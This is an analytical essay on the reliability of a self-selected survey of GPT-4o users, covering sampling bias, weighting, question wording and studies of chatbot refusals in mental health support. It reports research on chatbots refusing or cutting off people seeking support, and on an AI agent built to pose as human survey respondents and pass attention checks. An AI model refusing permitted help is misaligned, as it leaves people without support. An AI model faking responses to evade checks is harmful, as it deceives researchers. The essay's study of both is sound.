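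The formula also gives an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be as far off as the survey's. In this illustration it is about 1.3, so the 421 volunteers would have been little more useful than one randomly chosen user for estimating how many GPT-4o users had lost trust. If there were 80,000 users instead of the guessed 800,000, the correlation would be 0.064 instead of 0.02, but the effective sample size would still be about 1.3 because it depends only on σ and the size of the error.

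More responses from the same hashtag and forum wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. The usual formula for a margin of error, which assumes random sampling, gives the 94% a margin of about 2.3 points either way. With a hundred times as many respondents from the same places, the margin would shrink to about a quarter of a point, but the estimate would still be 94%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A random sample of 100 users would usually give an estimate within ten points of the true figure.

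For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large election study to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a poll and planning to vote for Donald Trump. This correlation would arise if 1% of eligible voters answered polls and Trump's supporters were a tenth of a percentage point less likely to answer than everyone else. In that case, 2.3 million pooled poll responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

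Size helps once a dataset covers nearly everyone, because the square root falls to zero as f approaches 1. But Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, even data on half of the US electorate, about 115 million people, would be worth at most 400 random responses.

### Vaccine surveys: a case with a known answer

Nobody has an independent count of GPT-4o users who lost trust or support, so we can't check whether Duchesne and Xu's percentages are accurate. Researchers could check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because US authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official record of how many adults had received a first dose.

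| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the chart and far from the official figure. By April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. The official figures were also imperfect because states reported some doses late, but even allowing for a 5% error in them, the Facebook survey was still 14 to 20 percentage points too high in May.

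The Facebook survey recruited people far more carefully than a campaign can. Each day its organisers showed an invitation to a random sample of active users at the top of their feed. People selected themselves only by having a Facebook account and deciding whether to answer. Even so, a small imbalance in who was counted was enough to cause the error. If 60% of adults had actually received a dose and the survey showed 77%, vaccinated people were only about 2.2 times as likely as others to be counted.

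*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024), by Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, found that the same Facebook survey also overestimated first-dose uptake in India, by 37 points on average. The correlation between responding and being vaccinated was only about 0.004, yet 25,000 responses a week were about as accurate as a random sample of two. A telephone survey with a proper sampling design did better, but it was still 14 points too high on average and had an effective sample size of nine. Selecting people at random doesn't guarantee accuracy if many of them never answer.

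This evidence shows that errors like those in the table above occur in practice, and that competent researchers with large budgets can make them. It does not establish the value of k for GPT-4o users.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If women are half of the population but only a quarter of the respondents, each woman's answer gets a weight of 2 and each man's a weight of two thirds. Researchers could weight the GPT-4o survey the same way, since it included questions about age and gender.

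Weighting by gender wouldn't correct the result if the harm itself made people answer. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who used GPT-4o had lost trust, and that in both groups those people were 15.7 times as likely to answer as the rest (k = 15.7). The survey would then show that 94% of each group had lost trust, so any weighted average would also be 94%. Splitting the sample further, by age or country, would produce more groups with the same error.

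Weighting can work when people answer because of a trait that is correlated with the harm, rather than because of the harm itself. Suppose a tenth of GPT-4o users are heavy users, and 80% of heavy users have lost trust, compared with 20% of light users. Then 26% of all users have lost trust. If heavy users are 36 times as likely to answer, they will make up 80% of the sample, and the survey estimate will be 68%. Giving heavy users a tenth of the total weight brings the estimate back to 26%.

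This correction works only if, within each group of heavy and light users, people who had lost trust were no more likely to answer than people who hadn't. A survey recruited through a complaints forum is unlikely to meet that condition. The correction also requires knowing how many heavy and light users there are, and for GPT-4o, OpenAI has that information. The estimate would also be less precise, because the few light users in the sample would get most of the weight. The 421 responses would give about as precise an estimate as 104 equally weighted ones.

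The vaccine surveys show that ordinary weighting can leave large errors uncorrected. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) explains that Facebook adjusted for non-response by age and gender. People without a college degree remained badly underrepresented, and Bradley and colleagues point out that this group was also less likely to be vaccinated. Education doesn't explain all of the error, though, because the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points.

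Bradley and colleagues also took one round of the Axios-Ipsos data and applied only the Facebook survey's weighting variables. The vaccination estimate was then two percentage points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage therefore came from whom it had recruited. Its organisers had supplied tablets to people without internet access. The 21 of them who took part in that round made up about 2% of the sample, but dropping them would have raised the estimate by half a point.

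Researchers can make a better correction when an official count exists for something closely related to the harm. From June 2021, another US survey weighted its COVID-19 results to the official vaccination rate, which by design removed the error in its vaccination estimate. If OpenAI published how many GPT-4o users the router had switched, and how often, researchers could weight respondents in the same way. This would correct for an excess of frequently switched users, but not for the possibility that, among users switched equally often, those who suffered were more likely to answer.

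Readers should therefore check what a "weighted" or "representative" survey was weighted by. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples, but they used the term inconsistently. Tahaei and colleagues also warn that some questions may intimidate members of marginalised groups into not taking part. Weighting gives more influence to the group members who did take part, but they may differ from those who were put off.

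### Whether comparisons inside the sample survive

Defenders of a self-selected survey can concede that its percentages are inflated and still argue that comparisons between respondents are sound. Everyone in the sample came through the same hashtag and forum, so whatever inflated one group's figure should have inflated the other's too. Duchesne and Xu's strongest claim of this sort is that 55.1% of current users with a disability or health condition lost necessary support, against 35.2% of those without one.

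The vaccine research offers some support for this defence. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey, which they had helped to design, against an early version of the critique. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had built it to detect changes and local differences. Such comparisons can be right even when the level is wrong, provided the bias stays roughly constant. By early May 2021 the survey ranked the states in nearly the same order as the official data. The rankings had matched poorly in late March, but the states' true rates were then so similar that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well.

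Their evidence on trends is weaker. They report that the survey's figures and the official ones rose together within each state, but this was an easy test to pass because the number of people who have ever had a first dose can only go up. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Yang and colleagues found that the effective sample size was larger for changes over time and for differences between men and women than for the overall rate. So comparisons can still be useful when bias makes the overall figure unreliable, but how useful they are depends on what is being compared.

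The GPT-4o survey had "accessibility" in one of its titles, so disability and harm could both have affected who answered. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, explain that when two traits both influence who enters a sample, the link between them inside the sample can differ from the link outside it. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. It can make a link appear where none exists, or weaken, exaggerate or reverse a real one.

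For example, suppose there are 20,000 GPT-4o users with a condition and 20,000 without, and exactly 10% of each group lost support. The router therefore affected both groups at the same rate.

| Group | Lost support | Of these, answered | Did not lose support | Of these, answered | Survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a condition | 2,000 | 110 | 18,000 | 90 | 55% |
| Without a condition | 2,000 | 49 | 18,000 | 90 | 35% |

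The survey reproduces Duchesne and Xu's gap almost exactly, although no gap exists among users. The response ratio is 11 for people with a condition and 4.9 for people without one. The ratios might differ because a disabled user who had lost support would recognise their own experience in the phrase "accessibility impacts", while an equally frustrated user without a disability might assume the survey was for someone else.

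Other combinations give the same survey result:

| True share who lost support, with a condition | True share, without | k, with a condition | k, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| 8% | 12% | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 5% | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 7.3% | 3.3% | 15.7 | 15.7 |

If the true shares were 8% and 12%, disabled users were less likely than others to lose support, and the survey reverses the order. If they were 20% and 5%, disabled users were four times as likely to lose support, and the survey shows a much smaller ratio. In that second case, if k for people without a condition had been about 23 instead of 10.3, the survey would have shown 55% for both groups despite the real gap.

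Disabled users who valued GPT-4o might have answered to defend it, whether or not the router had ever caused them problems, while others might have answered only if they had a complaint. We therefore don't know whether the survey overstated or understated the burden on disabled users.

The last row of the table is the best case for the defence, because k is the same in both groups. Even here, the survey shows a 20-point gap when the true gap is about four points. The odds ratio, which is the odds of losing support in one group divided by the odds in the other, is about 2.3 both in the survey and among all users. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* that selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged if the two traits affect a person's chance of selection independently, so that having both multiplies the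 chance by the product of their separate effects. The ratio of the two percentages can still change. In this row, it is 2.2 among all users but 1.6 in the survey.

Duchesne and Xu report a p-value below 0.001 for the gap, which means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference if the 421 people were a random sample. A significance test can't detect selection, even with a larger sample. Weighting each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of answering could in principle help correct for it. But Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that researchers often estimate those chances with a simple model that leaves out the interactions between traits that cause this bias.

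Self-selection is a practical problem, as a health app used early in the pandemic shows. Griffith and colleagues recount that members of the UK public used the app to report their symptoms and medicines. Users who took ACE inhibitors, which are common blood pressure drugs, were about twice as likely as others to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller set of the same data, the odds ratio was above four. When the researchers looked only at people who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. They calculated that selection alone could explain the original link. People on heart medicine might have been more willing to use the app, and people with symptoms might have been more likely to keep filling it in.

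Duchesne and Xu found that people who relied more on GPT-4o also reported larger improvements in their lives. But people who relied on it heavily without benefiting had little reason to answer a survey on the #keep4o hashtag. If they are missing from the sample, the link will look stronger than it is.

### A count of 199 people

Without an assumption about k, the survey puts almost no limits on the share of GPT-4o users who lost support. If there were 800,000 users, the answers are consistent with any share between 0.025% and 99.97%. The share would be 0.025% if only the 199 respondents who reported losing support had lost it, and 99.97% if everyone except the other 222 respondents had.

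The problem could be large even if the rate is low. If the true share was 5.4%, about 43,000 people lost support when they needed it, far more than the survey reached. But that estimate depends on guesses about k and the number of users. The survey itself counted about 199 people, 141 of them with a disability or health condition, who reported losing necessary support at a critical moment.

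## How wording and purpose shape the answers

The count of 199 people depends on the wording of a single question and would change if the other answer options changed. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, warns in its guide *Writing Survey Questions* that even accurate random sampling is wasted if the questions are ambiguous or biased.

Pollsters measure the effect of wording by giving one version of a question to a random half of their sample and another version to the rest. If the halves differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Duchesne and Xu report no such experiment, so we can't tell how many points their wording added or removed. But experiments on other topics show which features of a question can shift the answers.

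### Loaded words and missing answers

In a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of respondents favoured a law letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives". Only 44% favoured it when Pew described the same act as assisting patients in "committing suicide".

Some of the loaded words in the GPT-4o survey are in the answer options. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it showed GPT-4o writing its own eulogy, and Duchesne and Xu asked people who had seen this how they interpreted it. The question was neutral, but one option was "Offensive - Deeply disrespectful to users who rely on the model". Of the 332 people who had seen the demonstration, 233 (70%) chose it. That option combines taking offense with a reason for it, so we can't tell how many of the 233 would have given that reason themselves.

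Making an answer option more specific can have a larger effect. In January 2002, Pew Research Center found that 34% of Americans thought it was more important for President Bush to focus on foreign policy than on domestic policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it. "Lost necessary support at a critical moment" is a similarly vivid option.

The answer about lost support was one of four that Duchesne and Xu report for the question about routing. The others were using the service with hesitation, finding alternatives, and saying that this had not occurred. Three of the four apply only if the router disrupted something. The last has to cover people who were never switched, people who were switched and didn't mind, and people who got a better answer because of the switch. Someone who put off a conversation for an evening and was mildly annoyed has no obvious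 answer to choose, and might choose the one about lost support.

The question about a "cognitive bridge" had no moderate or minimal answer, so anyone GPT-4o helped a little had to overstate the benefit or deny it. Duchesne and Xu use the term for stable, predictable patterns that help autistic people process information, regulate themselves and handle interactions. Of 78 autistic users, 51% said GPT-4o "significantly improves" their cognitive processing and 38% reported "essential dependence". Duchesne and Xu admit that the missing options may have inflated the result, and they noticed that autistic respondents chose lower levels of assistance elsewhere in the survey. The question also combines several abilities, so a person GPT-4o helped to prepare for conversations, but not to stay calm, could reasonably have said yes.

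Agreement bias, the tendency to accept whatever statement a survey puts forward, may have added to this. Pew Research Center notes that it is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and when an interviewer is present. The bias should be weaker in an online form, which has no interviewer, but people who love a product can still easily accept a flattering description of it. Pew recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements instead of asking whether they agree with one.

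People also tend to choose from the answers a survey lists. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when it was one of five listed answers, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. Only 8% of those shown the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely.

Duchesne and Xu's question about long-term solutions shows how the listed answers can shape a policy demand. Among current GPT-4o users, 58% chose both a binding commitment to keep the model permanently and an open-source release, 31% chose only the commitment, 9% chose only the release, and about 1% chose "other". Every listed answer except "other" kept GPT-4o in existence, so the report's statement that 99% wanted it maintained or released is weak evidence of how they would have ranked other remedies. Only about four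 people chose "other", most commonly to ask for the guardrails or routing to be undone, although 94% of current GPT-4o users said that switching had reduced their trust. Many more would probably have chosen "let me turn off switching" if it had been listed.

The February follow-up had a more useful list of compromises that could replace the router, since the answers at least distinguish between designs that OpenAI could build. Of 108 people, 94% said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use. Non-intrusive safety pop-ups were acceptable to 62%, but escalation to a human was acceptable to only 18%.

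Lists on which people tick everything that applies can instead produce undercounts, because an empty box may mean "no", "I don't know" or "I stopped reading". Pew Research Center generally avoids such lists because it has found that asking about each item separately gives more accurate answers, especially on sensitive subjects. Duchesne and Xu let people report several experiences since August in one question, and 34% reported being unable to make long-term plans. If some people skimmed the list, the true figure for this sample could be higher.

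The survey also asked former and current users different questions about GPT-4o's help. Former users rated how much it had helped with their condition on a five-point scale. Current users first had to say whether they used it as an accessibility aid at all, and about 67 people with conditions said they used it for other purposes. In the report, 75.2% of those who had left rated the help as significant or essential, compared with 58.9% of those who stayed. The report concludes that the changes drove away the people who relied on GPT-4o most.

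Much of that gap may come from the extra yes-or-no question. One in four current users ended up at "no assistance", compared with 9.4% of former users. Among the rest, about 83% of current users and 79% of former users reported significant or essential help, a difference that chance could easily produce. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge the problem in their limitations but do not change the conclusion beside the chart.

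Better wording would not have changed every result. The question about OpenAI's public communication let people say that it had strengthened or weakened their trust, and 89.1% chose weakened. Even a balanced question can get mostly one-sided answers when the sample is recruited from a protest.

### Two items rewritten

The first three questions below could replace the routing item, and the fourth could replace the "cognitive bridge" item.

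| Neutral question | Answers |
|---|---|
| In the past 30 days, did ChatGPT ever answer you with a different model from the one you had selected? | Yes; no; not sure |
| Think of the most recent time. How did the switch affect what you were trying to do? | Helped a lot; helped a little; made no difference; hindered a little; hindered a lot; can't remember |
| In the past 30 days, did you ever need help but decide not to ask ChatGPT because it might switch models? | Yes; no; not sure |
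| When you have a lot of information to take in, does using GPT-4o make this easier or harder? | Much easier; a little easier; no difference; a little harder; much harder; I don't use it for this |

The routing questions separate being switched from staying away, which the original item combined. Asking about the most recent switch also stops people from choosing their worst one. But a 30-day window would miss most crises, so a survey about rare, serious harm would need another question that covers a longer period and lets people describe what happened.

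The last question drops the term "cognitive bridge", asks about one ability, and gives equal space to benefit and harm. Researchers could ask the same question about preparing for a conversation or calming down. Some respondents would still answer "much easier", and that answer would be more informative because they could have chosen "a little easier".

### Remembered wellbeing and imagined loss

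Duchesne and Xu asked people to rate their lives before GPT-4o, during stable access and after 7 August, all on one form. Someone who had started using the model at its release in May 2024 had to recall how they had felt at least 19 months earlier. People rarely remember that well enough to give a rating, so they tend to work it out from how they feel now and what they believe has changed.

Ratings given together also influence one another. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew Research Center they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance. A respondent who has just given the GPT-4o period a 9 may be inclined to give the periods before and after it a 4, especially if the survey is about what the model did for people.

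The averages give some reason to suspect that anger at OpenAI affected the answers. Users with conditions reported gaining 4.1 points and then losing 4.1, which put them back where they started even though they were all still using GPT-4o in December, with interruptions. Users without conditions gained 3.0 points and lost 3.8, so on average they rated life with unreliable access as worse than life before they had used the model. Some respondents may have been describing a real harm, since losing something can leave a person worse off than never having had it, but anger would produce the same averages.

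Answers to questions about a hypothetical future depend heavily on what the wording leads people to imagine. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. Support was 43% when Pew Research Center asked about the same action but added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

Duchesne and Xu asked how severe the impact of permanently losing GPT-4o would be, on a scale from "no impact" to "catastrophic". The scale had no option for people who expected to be better off. Autistic respondents also expected specific consequences, including sensory or cognitive overload (82%) and the loss of essential daily routines (62%). A question that mentioned six months' notice and help with moving to another model might have produced milder forecasts and a better guide to what OpenAI could do.

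Respondents could also have been asked about a real event, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o for most users in August. Questions could have covered what they did that day, whether they missed work or an appointment, and what they used instead. A day without the model is a poor proxy for losing it permanently, but people can remember it and sometimes check their memory against messages or a calendar.

### The comparison with antidepressants

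These remembered ratings are the basis for the claim that GPT-4o's benefit is comparable to that of antidepressants. Duchesne and Xu start from reviews of clinical trials that put the effect of antidepressants at a Cohen's d of about 0.30 to 0.36. Cohen's d is the difference between the average results of two groups, here drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, it converts to R² as follows:

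R² = d² / (d² + 4)

This gives 2.2% to 3.1%, so the conversion is correct. But the survey's 8.4% describes only the link between two self-reports, and the analysis had no equivalent of the placebo group because everyone in it had used GPT-4o.

The survey's R² can't measure benefit. If GPT-4o had raised everyone's wellbeing by exactly four points, reliance would explain none of the variation, and R² would be zero despite the large benefit. R² could also easily reach 8.4% if GPT-4o had helped no one but the people fondest of it reported both heavier reliance and a bleaker past.

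Even a large before-and-after gain wouldn't make the survey's results comparable to a drug trial's. Patients who take a placebo often improve too, because depression can lift with time and people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst. Researchers running a trial subtract that improvement to estimate the drug's effect. The survey counts any improvement from therapy, medication, a new job or the passing of time as a benefit of GPT-4o.

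The details of the analysis weaken the claim further. Duchesne and Xu say that accessibility benefits explain between 8.4% and 12.1% of the variation, but the 12.1% figure comes from a model that also includes hours of use, age, gender and whether people live in the United States. They call the benefits "dose-dependent", but people who described GPT-4o's help as essential reported a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 4.8 for those who called it significant. They suggest that the ten-point scale may have hidden larger gains at the top. This is possible, but their data still don't show a rising benefit there.

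Their sources are also weak. Judging by its title, one of the two reviews cited for the antidepressant figure is about psychotherapies for depression. The report also likens the effect to that of exercise but lists no source on exercise.

In May 2026, the campaign page *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* repeated the antidepressant comparison without any of these qualifications. It also listed "Medication reduced or eliminated" among the outcomes in users' testimonies. Someone deciding whether to keep taking an antidepressant could read the two together as medical evidence, which the survey does not provide.

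### Answering for a cause

What people know about a survey's purpose can change their answers even when the questions stay the same. Galesic and Tourangeau (2007), in *What is Sexual Harassment?*, presented a survey as the work of either a feminist organisation fighting harassment or a neutral research institute, and the answers differed significantly. They describe three possible reasons: respondents may try to help the sponsor by giving answers they think it can use, may take the sponsor as a clue to what an ambiguous question means, or may find it easier to remember events that fit the topic.

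All three could have affected the GPT-4o survey. Duchesne and Xu told people that their responses would support advocacy and legal analysis, so respondents who wanted to help knew which answers would be useful. "Necessary support" and "critical moment" are vague enough for the stated purpose to influence how people read them. A form about "accessibility impacts" would also remind people of an evening when the router interrupted them, but not of all the evenings when it didn't.

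But better recall can make a survey more accurate. Anderson, Namie and colleagues (2021) studied how a study's title affects reports of sexual violence. They couldn't tell whether the title "Sexual Assault" had increased reports, the other titles had suppressed them, or both. A bland title for the GPT-4o survey might likewise have led some disabled users to leave out real problems they didn't think were relevant.

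Strategic answering is more deliberate. A respondent who hesitates between "severe" and "catastrophic" may choose the stronger word because it might help save the model. The respondent need not invent an event, and may feel that the exaggeration is true in spirit. The incentive to exaggerate was probably strongest in the follow-up, which began four days after OpenAI announced the retirement date.

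Readers can't tell strategic answers from sincere ones from the data alone, but there is evidence that not all respondents exaggerated. The survey was advertised partly as being about accessibility, so anyone trying only to help the cause would have said they used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. About 67 people with conditions said they did not use it that way.

Shared language makes written answers harder to interpret. By December, people on the hashtag had been discussing the same grievances for four months. The words Lai examined in posts from August included "forced". Duchesne and Xu received 247 written examples of how GPT-4o had helped and displayed them as a word cloud, in which more common words appear larger. A word may be common because many people had the same experience or because they had read the same posts. If the survey asked for the date, the task and what happened next,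 respondents would find it harder to repeat what they had read.

### Repeat entries and chatbot answers

An open link also lets people answer more than once. Duchesne and Xu describe no check for duplicates, and someone with two email addresses could also have taken part in the follow-up twice. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened often.

Chatbots have made false entries much easier to produce. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the agent adopts a person's age, education, income and politics, and keeps track of its earlier answers. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Westwood ran it through 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made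 ten mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked to do things that few people can, such as reciting the US Constitution, it nearly always declined.

Telling respondents to choose the answer beginning with F would not stop such an agent. Duchesne and Xu's check was meant to catch people who click without reading, and it removed a dozen. Their two questions about the models were even easier to get past, because they excluded only people who got both wrong. If each had four possible answers, someone guessing at random would have had a 44% chance of staying in. A chatbot could have answered both correctly, and so could a campaigner submitting the form repeatedly.

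Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race. Those polls were close, with about 1,600 respondents each. Most of the GPT-4o results were not close, so producing them would take many more fakes. If 90% of genuine respondents had lost trust, 171 of the 421 responses would have to be fake to raise the figure to 94%. The figure for lost support is easier to distort, since 51 fakes could have raised it from 40% to 47.3%.

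Researchers disagree about how common AI agents are among survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study funded by the survey company Prolific, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human. At a thirteenth company, the figure was around 16%. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests that only 2.4% of verified humans failed. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one. The most effective test checked typing for signs such as unnaturally fast or evenly timed keystrokes and suspicious pasting.

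In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstated the danger. They point out that completing a survey from a supplied link does not show that an agent can survive on a commercial panel, where companies track identities, devices and behaviour over time. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound. A campaign survey shared through an open link on X has none of those defences, so a simple agent could complete it.

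Much survey fraud comes from people trying to earn money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The GPT-4o report mentions no payment, so any fraud there would more likely come from a few zealous supporters or opponents.

Genuine respondents may also have used a chatbot to help write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that in one pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. The proportion could be high among people who answer a survey because they depend on GPT-4o. In the follow-up, 91% of the 82 people who answered a question about their improved relationships said the model had made them better at explaining their thoughts and feelings to others.

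For some disabled respondents, using AI to write a testimony would be the accommodation that the survey was about. Others were answering in English as a second language. A test that rejects pasted text could remove both groups along with the bots. It would be fairer to ask respondents whether they used AI to write their answers, and what for, although they could lie.

### Wording and selection together

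A survey's title can affect both who answers and what they answer, and *The presentation of a web survey* (2009) treats these as separate sources of error. They need separate remedies. Random sampling would have solved the problem of recruiting people through a protest hashtag, but the question would still have needed rewriting because three of its four answer options described disruption.

Suppose that 10% of GPT-4o users really lost necessary support at a critical moment. The survey's 47.3% could then have arisen in any of these ways:

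| What went wrong | How much more likely harmed users were to answer | Share of unharmed respondents who chose "lost necessary support" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | 8.1 times | 0% |
| Only the question | Equally likely | 41% |
| Both | 3 times | 30% |

In the last case, neither fault has to be extreme. Rewriting the question but keeping the same respondents would lower the figure to 25%. Asking a random sample the original question would give 37%. Both changes would be needed to get the true figure of 10%.

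## What volunteers' accounts can establish

One genuine case is enough to show that refusals can harm people, however the person came to report it. Showing this doesn't require a random sample or a percentage.

Self-selection helps when a harm is rare. If refusals seriously harm one user in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 37% chance of including none of them, and if it does include any, it will probably include only one or two. Researchers who post in a forum where such people gather might find dozens. They can then ask what happened, in what order, and what each person did next. The answers suggest which groups a larger study should cover.

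Volunteers sometimes notice faults that a company's own tests miss. In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude's work had got worse. Anthropic later admitted that it had not at first reproduced the problems, either in its tests or in its staff's own use. One was a bug that made Claude seem forgetful, and another was an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt its coding. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints were about quality, not refusals, but they show that users can be right about a problem even when the provider can't reproduce it.

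### Refusals in mental health support

The interviews by Tang and colleagues are the best example so far of using volunteers' accounts to study refusals. In August 2025 they opened a two-week survey to US adults who used chatbots for mental health support, and to professionals who provide such support. They recruited users through Reddit forums, university Slack channels and personal networks, and encouraged them to share the link. They recruited professionals through community organisations and professional bodies.

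All 53 respondents chose to take part, and each received $5. Thirty-two were users and 21 were professionals, ranging from psychiatrists to peer support workers. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

A chatbot had refused 13 of the 32 users (41%) while they were seeking support. Tang and colleagues warn that people with memorable experiences may have been more likely to take part, and they don't present this figure as a rate for all such users. Their main finding is that a refusal affects people in five stages, the first of which begins before the chatbot declines anything.

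| Stage | Harms described | Benefits described or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People who saw the chatbot as a friend felt betrayed when it declined | An early explanation of its limits could prevent some of the disappointment |
| Trigger | The chatbot misread harmless requests; a question about a prayer drew the reply that it couldn't break curses | Users accepted the need to stop misuse, but wanted a clarifying question first |
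| Wording | Users felt shamed or abandoned | A message that blamed the system's limits felt kinder than one that seemed to blame the user |
| Referral | Advice to seek help could be patronising, out of reach or frightening | It could direct a person in danger to human care |
| Aftermath | Trust was damaged, and the chatbot had no way to repair it | Some users calmed down, or later decided that the refusal had been reasonable |

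The referral stage shows why interviews can be more useful than a tick box. The man who came to think ChatGPT was right to direct him to help lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A woman in the study avoided 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she feared a call could bring the police to her door. Both would answer yes if a survey asked whether a chatbot had referred them to professional help.

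The same woman used chatbots to help manage a disability, which let her save her energy for the people she was able to see. Without ChatGPT, she said, she would be "more alone and more sad". One person's account can't establish the GPT-4o survey's claim that refusals hurt disabled users more than others. But she describes how they might, and researchers could ask a representative sample of disabled users about it.

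The professionals were more favourable to refusals. They generally supported referring people to human care because a chatbot's reply in a crisis is unpredictable, although one therapist said that a bare crisis number might feel as if the AI was hanging up. She also discussed a case in which someone had asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She could see why it declined, but she would first have asked why the person needed the drug, since a landlord, for example, might have offered to accept it instead of rent. The professionals were mostly judging written cases about people they had never met, so their statements about harm were informed predictions.

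The survey also asked both groups to rate scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few people. Both averages are close to the neutral 4, which is surprising because the scenarios came mostly from complaints. Respondents rated refusals as more harmful in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). These ratings are opinions about hypothetical users, and nobody followed real users to see how they fared.

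The researchers' search for scenarios returned 2,791 results, of which they kept 18. Most of the Reddit posts about being refused concerned therapists, clinics or crisis services, so a keyword count would mostly have measured refusals by people and organizations rather than by AI.

### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly cut off an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because the protective measure causes it, and it adds to the original distress.

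Ni and Yang observe that people who confide in a chatbot can become attached to it. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment without a transition, because the patient may feel abandoned. Ni and Yang reason that a sudden refusal could have a similar effect, particularly on people with a history of rejection or trauma. Such people might then stop seeking help from chatbots or humans, which could put them in physical danger.

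Ni and Yang measured none of this and say they are offering a framework "rather than definitive causal claims". Their only case is an anonymised post from the Chinese social network RedNote, by a user who felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. The figure doesn't measure how many of them received a refusal or were worse off because of it.

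The interviews by Tang and colleagues support the early part of the argument, since several users described a refusal as a loss or a betrayal. They support the last part much less. One user who felt let down by ChatGPT turned to Google's Gemini, and the man near the hospital eventually accepted the advice to seek help. The danger that Ni and Yang fear remains a hypothesis, though neither outcome rules it out.

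It is also unclear whether the abruptness of refusals causes the hurt. Ni and Yang propose a "Compassionate Completion Standard", which would have a chatbot acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule that applies, offer at least two safe options and help plan the next step. But the woman who preferred blunt refusals told Tang and colleagues that gentle ones polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. If many users feel as she does, a softer script could make refusals worse for them. Stating the rule openly would address part of her objection.

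A trial could settle this by randomly assigning users to different kinds of refusal. Ni and Yang call for such trials and want researchers to check whether the gentler steps prolong dangerous conversations. They also say future studies must separate the harm caused by the refusal from vulnerability that existed before it.

### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. In the United States, patients and doctors can report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without proving that the drug caused it. FDA staff search the reports for signals, which are possible links between a drug and an illness that deserve investigation. They look at the timing of the symptom, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and whether the symptom went away when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they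 resumed. They also check whether one symptom makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Many cases go unreported, others appear twice, and a news story or lawsuit can prompt many new reports. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

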